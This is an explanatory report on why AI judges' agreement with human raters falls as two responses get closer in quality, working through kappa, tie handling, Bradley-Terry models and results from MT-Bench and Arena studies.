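# How AI judge agreement with humans falls as the quality gap between responses narrows

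## How agreement between AI judges and people is measured

An AI judge is a language model that scores a response written by another model, or picks the better of two responses. Developers use AI judges in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. The uses listed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judges, include comparing models automatically and producing feedback to train new models. In both cases the judge replaces a human rater, so the usual test of a judge is how often its choice matches a human vote on the same pair of responses.

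The share of pairs on which an AI judge and a person agree is high when one response is clearly better, and it falls as the two responses become closer in quality. It falls partly because people also disagree with one another about close pairs, and no single verdict can match two people who voted differently. How much of the fall is due to the judge depends on the pairs and on how the researchers counted agreement.

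### What the judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described two formats, one or the other of which most later work uses. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and returns A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the researcher treats the one with the higher score as the winner. The paper also introduced two collections of human votes that recur throughout this literature: MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions and votes mostly from graduate students, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply.

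Separate grading requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it is coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores gave both responses the same score on 67% of pairs. Asking the judge to choose directly between the responses reduced ties to 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference standard favoured one response, the direct choice was right 78.5% of the time. So most of those ties came from the scale rather than the judge's inability to tell the responses apart. A study of close pairs that relies on separate scores may therefore miss preferences the same judge could have given.

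Pairwise comparison has a different weakness, position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. The common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time, and record a tie unless it picks the same winner both times. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) applied this method to five recent judges on 4,000 Arena battles, and the judges tied on 11.6% to 22.1% of them. Nearly all of these ties came from the swap. For Claude Opus 5.5, 10.6 of the 11.6 percentage points were battles where the verdict changed with the order. Such ties show that the judge's verdict was unstable, whereas a person who votes for a tie has usually compared the two answers and found them about equally good.

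Position bias and self-preference are two reasons to check AI judges against people. Arena, the company behind the Arena votes, reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

### Agreement, chance and kappa

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. Human-human agreement is the same probability for two different people, and researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with humans to it. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), for instance, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.65, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.70.

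Comparing judge-human agreement with human-human agreement slightly favours the judge, as Zheng and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human-human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people and scores two thirds, simply by siding with the majority. Exceeding human-human agreement therefore does not by itself show that a judge has better judgement than a person.

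Measured agreement also depends on which human verdict the AI judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in 51%.

Two raters will sometimes agree by chance. If both pick A or B at random, they agree half the time. If they can also call a tie, and all three verdicts are equally likely, they agree a third of the time. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore 10 points above chance when researchers drop ties and about 27 points above chance when they keep them.

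Real verdicts are rarely equally likely, and Cohen's kappa allows for this. It takes the observed agreement and subtracts what the two raters would reach if each kept the same mix of verdicts but handed them out at random:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be far from the raw agreement rate, as counts from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* show. In that paper, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied when an AI assistant should ask a clarifying question. They had people read logged conversations and mark whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them, then compared those marks with the verdicts of a language model playing the user.

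| | Model: satisfied | Model: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: satisfied** | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| **Person: not satisfied** | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| **Total** | 71 | 18 | 89 |

The two agree on 64 + 8 = 72 of 89 conversations, or 81%. But both are satisfied most of the time, so chance alone would produce much of this agreement. The agreement expected by chance is (74/89 × 71/89) + (15/89 × 18/89), or 0.70. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.37. If satisfied and unsatisfied verdicts had been equally common, the same 81% would have given a kappa of 0.62.

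Lopsided labels can also make kappa useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this problem with RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs, each with one response marked as better. The standard loading script always puts the better response first, so the correct label is always A. A judge's observed agreement then equals its expected agreement, and kappa is zero for every judge, however good. Once they shuffled the positions, the same benchmark gave kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. For a similar reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for validation sets that were deliberately made lopsided, including one on which human raters agreed on 49 of 50 items.

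### What happens to ties

The treatment of ties can move an agreement figure by almost thirty points. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of answers, 96 comparisons in all, after a judge built on GPT-4o-mini had scored each answer separately. The people called 39 of the 96 equally good. On the other 57 they preferred the answer with the higher score 41 times. Here are three ways to turn those counts into a percentage:

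| Treatment of the 39 ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 41 / 57 | 72% |
| Count them as misses | 41 / 96 | 43% |
| Give half credit for each | (41 + 19.5) / 96 | 63% |

The study reports 72% agreement with ties dropped, with a 95% interval from 59% to 82%. This is a fair measure of how often the judge agrees with a person who sees a difference, but it is a poor measure of how the judge does on close pairs. Ties are the pairs that a person could not separate, so dropping them removes 41% of the comparisons here, including many of the closest, and leaves an easier set. A study that drops ties and then reports how much agreement falls on close pairs probably understates that fall.

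The effect also appears when AI judges are compared with each other. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, two AI judges agreed on 66% of items when ties counted as a label, and on 82% of the items where neither judge called a tie.

People and AI judges also differ in how often they call a tie. Users call roughly 30% to 40% of Arena battles draws, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of single-turn Arena queries. This difference limits agreement when ties are counted. If people call a tie on 35% of pairs and the judge on 4%, agreement cannot exceed 69%, even if the judge picks the winner people chose on every pair that has one.

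In the largest recent study comparing raw agreement with kappa, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. They argue that the gap arises because raw agreement gives judges credit for matching people by chance.

Chance agreement alone does not seem to explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, but the chance level given for kappa, about one third, applies to data that includes them. With 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.78 at a chance level of one third and 0.70 at one half, both well above the reported 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 with chance at one third requires observed agreement of about 65%, very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4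 on MT-Bench with ties counted. The most likely explanation is that kappa covers all three verdicts while the raw figure covers only two, so a large part of the gap comes from including human ties. Results from RewardBench, which has no human ties, support this. The best judge there has 95.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.90, about what chance correction alone would give. Reporting kappa alongside raw agreement is still good advice, but the gap of 33 to 41 points is not a measure of chance agreement.

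Han and Kim kept only human votes that picked a winner but let the judges' ties stand as a third verdict, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. The median kappa among their judges is 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the human votes divide evenly between left and right, that kappa corresponds to about 56% agreement over all battles, or about 64% over the battles on which the judge chose a side. The difference between this 0.22 and the 0.48 from MT-Bench doesn't by itself show that judges have become worse.

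### Four ways to measure the margin

To show that agreement falls as the quality gap narrows, a study must also measure the gap, here called the margin. Researchers have measured it in four ways.

The easiest measure of the quality gap to obtain is the difference in strength between the two models that wrote the responses, taken from their win rates or ratings over many votes. It shows which model tends to do better, so it is the same for every pair of responses those two models produce. A rater's stated strength of preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better", shows how far apart one person found two particular responses. A separate quality score, which may come from human ratings, a stronger model or known correctness, measures the gap without anyone comparing the two responses side by side. The share of people who agree on the winner shows how one-sided a group's opinion is.

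These four measures can diverge even in simple cases, so they don't all reflect the same quantity. If two answers are identical except that one has a misspelled word, nearly everyone would choose the clean one and call the difference slight. If one reply to someone's personal problem is blunt and another is gentle, readers might divide evenly even though each has a firm preference.

Tang and colleagues sorted 106,000 Arena battles by the difference between the two models' ratings and found that the chance of users declaring a draw was almost the same across the range, dipping slightly only in the most mismatched tenth of battles. If evenly matched models produced evenly matched responses, draws would be concentrated where the ratings are close. The type of question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most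 objective ones. A weak model and a strong one will both name the capital of France correctly, for example. A study that groups pairs by the gap in model strength will therefore have some indistinguishable responses in its widest-gap group and some clearly unequal ones in its narrowest.

There is less evidence about the other measures. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) point out that asking raters how close a pair is assumes they can estimate closeness reliably. They also knew of no systematic study of how well disagreement among annotators tracks the gap in quality. Quality scores have a different problem, which Brocai and Becker concede for one of their two datasets. Teachers compared school texts for ease of understanding, so the scores reflect what teachers think students will understand, which may differ from what students do understand.

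A more practical drawback of using the share of people who agree is that it requires several votes on the same pair, and most large collections have only one. Han and Kim found that when three judges from different companies all chose a side in a battle, all three went against the human voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have preferred a response that most people would have rejected, in which case competent judges would all disagree with the vote. With a single vote per battle, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

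## What human disagreement alone would predict

Even an AI judge that always picked the response most people prefer would agree with individual voters less often when the responses were of similar quality, because the voters themselves are more divided over them. Statisticians have modelled such splits for about a century, and their model can be used to calculate how far agreement would fall with such a judge.

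### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each response a hidden strength. If one response is stronger than the other by d, the chance that a person prefers it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The margin d is the difference in strength between two responses, on a scale derived from people's votes, and p is the probability that a voter prefers the stronger one. When the two are equally strong, d is 0 and p is 0.50. A margin of 0.85 gives p = 0.70, and a margin of 2.2 gives p = 0.90. Because the scale comes from votes, "better" means only that more people prefer the response, whether or not it is more accurate.

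The idea goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which starts from the fact that one observer will judge the same two specimens of handwriting differently on different occasions. Thurstone supposed that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The observer's choice between two specimens with similar typical values will therefore often reverse. Thurstone used a normal curve for the fluctuations, whereas the formula above uses a logistic curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces that formula to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and its many uses now include training language models on human preferences. Bradley's *Paired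 Comparisons* (1982) notes that the two curves give very similar results in practice.

### What the model implies for agreement

Take a pair on which a share p of people prefer the better response, and let two people vote independently. The model has no ties, so each must pick a winner. They both choose the better response with probability p² and both choose the worse one with probability (1 − p)², so

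human-human agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a majority share p of voters prefers one response in a pair, a judge that picks that response matches a randomly chosen voter with probability p. Picking the other response would lower this to 1 − p, so p is the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with a single human vote that any judge could reach on that pair.

Real judges sometimes pick the minority's choice. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the majority's choice, and suppose that its errors are independent of the voter's. The two agree if both pick the majority's choice or if neither does:

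judge-human agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

If q equals p, this reduces to human-human agreement, because the judge then behaves like one more voter. The table compares the three quantities for a judge that picks the majority's choice 80% of the time on every pair.

| Share preferring the better response (p) | Difference in strength (d) | Human-human agreement | Agreement ceiling | Agreement of a judge with q = 0.8 |
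|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 50.5% | 55% | 53% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 58% | 70% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 82% | 90% | 74% |

This judge is no worse on close pairs than on clear ones, so human disagreement accounts for all of the 21-point drop in its agreement with people from the bottom row to the top.

In the first two rows, the judge also agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, because it sides with the majority more reliably than a single person does, as in the earlier example of three voters. The formula gives this result whenever q is greater than p. Matching human-human agreement is therefore easy on close pairs but hard on clear ones.

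Zheng and colleagues found this pattern on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. They took this to mean that GPT-4's verdicts were close to those of the majority. The model supports that reading and limits how much GPT-4 could have improved. If human-human agreement averages H over a set of pairs, the average ceiling must lie between H and ½ + ½√(2H − 1). The ceiling is at the lower end if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and at the upper end if people split to the same degree on every pair. For H = 81%, the ceiling is between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4 was at most about four points below it. This estimate is rough because each agreement figure excludes its own raters' ties and so covers a slightly different set of pairs.

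A judge will usually score higher against a majority label than against single votes. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers studies with three human coders per text, individual language models generally agreed more with the label chosen by at least two coders than with single coders. Using the majority label raised Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, by 0.08 on average. The formula predicts such a rise. If 70% of people prefer the better response, a majority of three will choose it 78% of the time, and the judge in the table would match that majority on 67% of pairs instead of 62%.

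People don't always match the majority label either. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that the highest achievable score therefore depends on the task, and that without knowing it one cannot tell a good score from a poor one. Their test avoids this problem by replacing one human label in a panel with the model's label. The model passes if disagreement within the panel grows by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the default prompt. In many of these, the replacement increased the panel's agreement, which in this report's terms means the model was more likely than a typical person to choose what most people chose.

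When there are only a few votes per pair, the average share of votes on the winning side overestimates the ceiling. Five people choosing at random must split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so the winning side averages about 69% even though the true ceiling is 50%. In *TASTE* (2026), a set of preferences from professional designers, five designers judged the colour harmony of AI-generated designs, and the winning side averaged 72%. But two designers agreed on only about 55% of pairs, which by the limit given above puts the average ceiling at 66% or lower.

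### How much of the fall is due to the judge

Suppose that on clear pairs people choose the better response 95% of the time, and so does the judge. Agreement is then 90.5%. On close pairs both do so 60% of the time, and agreement is 52%. It has fallen by 38.5 points. To see how much of this comes from each side, change one at a time:

| | Judge picks the majority's choice 95% of the time | Judge picks it 60% of the time |
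|---|---|---|
| **People split 95 to 5** | 90.5% | 59% |
| **People split 60 to 40** | 59% | 52% |

Whichever is counted first, human disagreement or the judge's additional errors, accounts for 31.5 points of the fall in agreement, and the other accounts for only 7. This is because the two causes multiply, so once either has brought agreement close to 50%, the other can lower it little further. Nothing in the data favours one order over the other. Averaging the two orders would assign 19.25 points to each cause, but a study that reports this division has chosen a convention.

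The distance to the ceiling is free of this problem, since the ceiling depends only on how people vote. On the close pairs it is 60% − 52%, or 8 points, and all 8 are due to the judge. In general the distance is

ceiling − agreement = (2p − 1)(1 − q)

A judge's agreement with humans can be close to the ceiling set by human disagreement even when the judge is often wrong. In the example, the judge's error rate rises from 5% on clear pairs to 40% on close ones, but its distance from the ceiling only grows from 4.5 points to 8. Each error lowers agreement less when people are divided. A judge that always picked the minority's choice would fall 90 points below the ceiling on the clear pairs but only 20 points below it on the close ones.

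A researcher who knows how people split can correct for this and recover the judge's accuracy:

q = ½ + (agreement − ½) / (2p − 1)

With 52% agreement and p = 0.6, the correction recovers q = 0.6. It becomes useless as p approaches one half, because it divides by a number close to zero. If people split 55 to 45, a perfect judge reaches 55% agreement and a coin toss reaches 50%. It takes nearly 400 votes to bring the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate down to five points, which is the whole gap between the perfect judge and the coin toss. Brocai and Becker likewise note that human noise sets a minimum for disagreement on close pairs, so researchers can learn little about a judge's quality from those pairs. They also argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking.

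### Errors that judges and people share

The formula for judge-human agreement fails if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as people. Suppose people and the judge each choose the correct response in 60% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 52% of pairs. But suppose half of the pairs contain a confident wrong answer that misleads both the judge and most readers, so that each is right on 30% of those pairs and 90% of the others. If their errors are independent within each group, they would agree on 58% of the misleading pairs and 82% of the rest, or 70% overall.

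That is 18 points more than the formula predicts from the averages. The ceiling is 80%, because a judge that always picked the popular answer would match 70% of voters on the misleading pairs and 90% on the others. A researcher might have mistaken 60% for the ceiling, but the judge's agreement is already higher than that. A ceiling therefore has to be calculated from how people voted on each pair, not from accuracy against an answer key. High agreement also doesn't show that the judge is right, since some of it here comes from shared mistakes.

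Even without trick answers, applying the formula to the average p and average q can underestimate the judge's overall agreement. This happens when people agree more on some pairs than on others and the judge does better on the pairs where they agree more.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the relationship more realistically. In their framework, called Bridge, the judge responds to the same hidden preference score as people do, but features such as length or formatting can also push its verdict one way or the other. For a judge that must choose between two responses, a simple version is

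log-odds that the judge picks the better response = βd + γx

where β is how strongly it responds to the human preference, x is the difference in some feature, and γ is the judge's extra liking for that feature. Take β = 1, and suppose the judge's liking for long answers lowers the log-odds by 0.5 when the better answer is the shorter one. On a clear pair with d = 3, its chance of picking the better answer falls from 95% to 92%. On a close pair with d = 0.2, it falls from 55% to 43%, and the judge now picks the worse answer more often than not. A modest bias that hardly shows on clear pairs can therefore decide the verdict on close ones. Asking the judge repeatedly and taking its most common answer would make this worse, because the bias pushes the same way each time.

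Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge to six judges on two benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, and could then bring the judges' scores closer to human ratings. They also warn against removing every apparent bias. If people prefer long answers as strongly as the judge does, removing the judge's preference for length will reduce its agreement with them.

### Noise and taste

An even split can also mean either that no one can tell the responses apart and everyone is guessing, or that half of the voters firmly prefer short answers and the other half long ones. The difference only appears when the same people vote again. In the table below, each population divides evenly between response A and response B. The groups are of equal size and have opposite favourites.

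| Population | Votes for A | Two different people agree | The same person repeats their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each group picks its favourite 80% of the time | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| Each group always picks its favourite | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A judge that gives everyone the same verdict can match at most 50% of votes in any of the three populations. In the first, where everyone is guessing, no judge can do better. Tastes differ in the other two, so a judge that knew which group a voter belonged to could match 80% of votes in the second and all of them in the third. The 50% ceiling therefore comes partly from giving a single verdict to people with different tastes.

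Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes between two options can never separate these cases, however many votes there are. Repeat votes from the same people make it possible to separate them. The researcher subtracts the rate at which people disagree with their own earlier votes from the rate at which different people disagree, which leaves the disagreement due to lasting differences between people. In the second row of the table, this is 50% − 32%, or 18 points. The proof assumes that the second vote is a fresh judgement; people who remember their first answer will seem more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues also consider voters who would have called a tie but had to choose. Detecting them requires a ballot that allows ties or abstentions.

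A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show that individual annotators are inconsistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the same formula can arise when every annotator is perfectly consistent and only their individual biases differ. Thurstone saw this risk in 1927. His law of comparative judgment applied first to a single observer, and he thought it safe to extend it to a group as long as the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices".

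Bradley recounts an example from his 1952 paper with Terry in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, trying each pair of diets five times. The first taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7. In the pooled results, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which is consistent with no difference between them. But a difference this large between the tasters would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the near-even pooled result came mainly from their different tastes.

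Results for AI-generated material suggest that both noise and taste contribute to disagreement. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated video, one annotator judged 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them, whereas different annotators agreed 66.9% of the time on average. If that annotator was typical, subtracting the 10.3% self-disagreement from the 33.1% disagreement between annotators would leave 22.8 points, or about two thirds of the total, due to lasting differences. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on one person, and the annotators differed widely. One called the winner "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons and another in 62.6%.

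Chat responses seem to produce less stable votes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and one of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some of these comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. When they had first rated an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Differences in taste between people cannot explain the changes, because each person is compared only with themselves. If all the changes were reversals and all the pairs were equally close, even a judge that always picked the answer each person usually prefers would match a single vote only about 80% of the time.

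Zheng and colleagues found similar signs that people's votes can be tentative. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's verdict, and in 34% of cases the person was willing to switch. Some of these people may have been persuaded by GPT-4's argument or deferred to it, so this is weaker evidence of noise in the votes than a blind second vote would be.

*TASTE* tries to separate noise from taste without repeat votes. Five designers ranked four designs for each prompt, and the researchers looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, but the observed rates were 6% to 15%. The paper concludes that the designers shared a weak common ranking with individual noise and did not form factions.

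The low rates count against purely random rankings, but they don't rule out factions. If five designers split into two camps, each with its own fixed ranking, the larger camp wins every comparison. The majority's preferences then match that camp's ranking, which contains no cycles. The test can detect some arrangements of three or more factions, but it would miss a group divided in two.

A better test would need a dataset in which several people judge the same pair and each person's label is kept, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that such datasets are scarce. PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, has only one participant per conversation. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

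## Agreement by the difference in strength between two models

Few datasets have several votes on the same pair of responses, but nearly all record which models wrote the two responses. Researchers can estimate each model's strength from its results over many comparisons, then check whether AI judges agree with people less often when the two models are evenly matched. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023, producing the first widely cited measurement of the fall in agreement.

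### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench votes

Zheng and colleagues had six models answer MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions. The strongest was GPT-4 and the weakest was LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as a chatbot. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The researchers asked them to use the tie button sparingly and let them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

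| | Ties dropped | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| **First answers: GPT-4 and a person** | 85% | 66% |
| **First answers: two people** | 81% | 63% |
| **Follow-up answers: GPT-4 and a person** | 85% | 66% |
| **Follow-up answers: two people** | 82% | 67% |

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other in three of the four comparisons. The 85% for first answers covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons with a human vote. It leaves out the other 36%, in which the person or GPT-4 called a tie.

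Zheng and colleagues also estimated the agreement ceiling by checking how often a person's vote matched the majority vote on the same pair. Excluding ties, the two matched 90% of the time for first answers and 91% for follow-ups, five or six points above GPT-4's agreement. This estimate adds almost nothing to the human-human figures. The 1,343 first-answer votes cover 821 pairs, so most pairs had three votes or fewer. When a pair has two or three votes and no ties, the average share on the winning side is (1 + H)/2, where H is human-human agreement. Human-human agreement of 81% and 82% therefore gives 90.5% and 91%, which match the reported figures to within half a point. With so few votes per pair, the winning side's share overestimates the ceiling, as it did for the five designers, so the earlier range of 81% to 89% is safer.

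Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of models, again dropping ties, and plotted it against the difference between the two models' win rates. Agreement rose from 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

### A judge that never reads the answers

A judge that ignored both answers and always voted for the model people prefer overall would agree with voters exactly as often as the stronger model wins. If the win-rate difference D is the stronger model's share of the votes minus the weaker one's, this judge's agreement would be (1 + D)/2, which is 50% when the models are level, 70% when they are 40 points apart and 95% when they are 90 points apart. Its agreement rises more with D than GPT-4's does, so rising agreement is no evidence that a judge has compared the answers.

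Zheng and colleagues give no formula for the win-rate difference, so D, as defined above, is only one possible definition. They define a model's win rate as its average against all the other models. Over MT-Bench's eight categories of question, GPT-4's win rate averages 64% and LLaMA-13B's 9%, a difference of 55 points, but GPT-4 would probably lead by much more in a direct contest. Under either definition, the agreement of the judge that never reads the responses would start near 50% and rise towards 100%, though at a different rate. It is also unclear whether the win rates come from people's votes or from GPT-4's verdicts.

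If a judge does read the answers, its agreement with humans need not rise as the difference in strength between the two models grows. In the next table, 90% of people prefer the better answer on each question, and the models differ only in how often they write the better answer.

| Questions on which the stronger model writes the better answer | Stronger model's win rate | Agreement of a judge that always picks the stronger model | Agreement of a judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time |
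|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 75% | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 74% |

The last column is flat because every pair is equally clear, whichever model wrote the better answer. A reading judge's agreement rises with the gap between models only if the pairs become clearer or the judge makes fewer errors. On MT-Bench the pairs probably did become clearer. LLaMA-13B won only 2% to 15% of its comparisons, depending on the category, and in the paper's opening example it answers a request for three examples by repeating one phrase. But a judge could also learn to recognize such a model by its style and vote against it without checking the content. Either would produce the curve that Zheng and colleagues found.

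The left end of the curve is more informative because knowing which model wrote which answer doesn't help a judge when the two models win equally often. GPT-4 still agreed with people about 70% of the time there. This is possible because evenly matched models still give answers of unequal quality to individual questions. Suppose each of two models writes the better answer to half of the questions, and 80% of people prefer the better answer. Each model then wins half of the votes, and a judge that picks the better answer 83% of the time agrees with 70% of the votes.

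Differences between subjects have the same effect. On MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B's win rate was 6 points below GPT-3.5's on humanities questions and 46 points below on mathematics questions, so any single figure for the gap between the two models averages over very different margins. The 70% is therefore GPT-4's agreement on a mixture of close and clear pairs, and its agreement on the close pairs alone was probably lower.

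Dropping ties raises the left end further, because it removes more comparisons when the models are close, and those it removes are the hardest for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 99% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 68% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Chance may lower the left end. Six models make 15 pairs, so if the curve uses the 859 first-answer comparisons, each point has 57 on average and a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at 70% agreement. With that much uncertainty, the lowest of the 15 points is likely to be low partly by chance.

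### How much of the 2023 curve is human disagreement

Zheng and colleagues did not report how often people agreed with each other at each win-rate difference, but the ceiling formulas put limits on it. If GPT-4 agreed with people 98% of the time at the right end of the curve, then on average at least 98% of votes there must have gone to the more popular answer, and two people must have agreed at least 96% of the time. Human-human agreement over all pairs was only 81%, so it must have been below 81% for some of the more evenly matched models. People therefore also agreed with each other less when the models were closer, which accounts for part of the fall in GPT-4's agreement with them.

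When the two models were closest in strength, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 70% of the time. How much of the shortfall from 100% was due to disagreement among the voters depends on how often two voters agreed with each other. They must have agreed at least 58% of the time, because otherwise no judge could have reached 70%. If they agreed exactly 58% of the time, 70% was the highest agreement any judge could reach, and the voters' disagreement explains the whole shortfall. If they agreed 75% of the time, the highest agreement a judge could reach was between 75% and 85%, and GPT-4 fell 5 to 15 points short of it. The published figures fit either case.

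The MT-Bench votes are public, so anyone could calculate the missing human curve, but it would be imprecise. There are 479 pairs of human votes on first answers in which neither person called a tie, or about 32 for each pair of models. The margin of error for each pair of models would be about 14 points, nearly as large as the shortfall in question.

### Nine strong models and five recent judges

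Most models that people compare today are far closer in strength than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. Han and Kim tested recent judges on such models, using a public set of Arena battles that LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) dates to between 17 April and 25 July 2025. They kept only single-question battles in which the user picked a winner. Excluding ties and "both bad" votes removed 27% of the battles that had passed the earlier filters.

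They then selected nine models by number of battles, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The 4,000 battles in the main analysis cover 33 of the 36 possible pairs of models, with about 120 per pair. In ten of the 33 pairs, the votes showed no statistically significant preference for either model.

Five judges read every battle in both orders. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting these verdicts, but they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. The table converts each judge's kappa to approximate agreement with voters, using the same method as for the median kappa of 0.22 earlier, and covers only the battles in which that judge picked a winner.

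| Judge | Kappa | Agreement when the judge picks a winner (estimate) | Pairs of models ranked in the opposite order to voters, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 15 |

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found 87% agreement between GPT-4 and Arena voters with ties dropped, so the drop to between 54% and 70% can't be explained by Arena users being harder to match than graduate students. The models in the 2023 battles ranged from GPT-4 down to Dolly-12B, a much weaker system. All nine of Han and Kim's models are strong, and the best judges' 70% matches GPT-4's agreement at the left end of the MT-Bench curve, where the two models are closest in strength. The narrower gap is the most likely reason for the drop, but the users,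 their questions and the judges also changed.

A judge that always picks the stronger model without reading the responses also does badly here. It would match at least about 57% of votes, because the stronger model won at least 60% of the votes in 23 of the 33 pairs and at least half in the other ten. Four of the five judges beat this minimum, but Opus and Sonnet may not have beaten the non-reading judge's actual score, which would be higher if the stronger models' vote shares were often well above those thresholds. GPT-6 Luna fell below the minimum. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off and could not tell whether that setting or the model itself was responsible.

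The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the disagreement reflects different standards rather than error.

### From single votes to rankings

Flash-Lite and Haiku each disagreed with about three votes in ten, yet they ranked the nine models almost as the voters did. If most of these disagreements come from unpredictable votes, they cancel out over the 120 or so battles between two models. Han and Kim tested this by drawing repeated samples of battles. With 25 verdicts per pair of models, each judge reliably found the voters' overall preference on 22 of the 23 pairs in which the stronger model won at least 60% of votes. On eight of those pairs, human votes were that reliable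 only in samples of 50 or more. A single verdict from either judge was therefore a better guide to the voters' overall preference than a single human vote.

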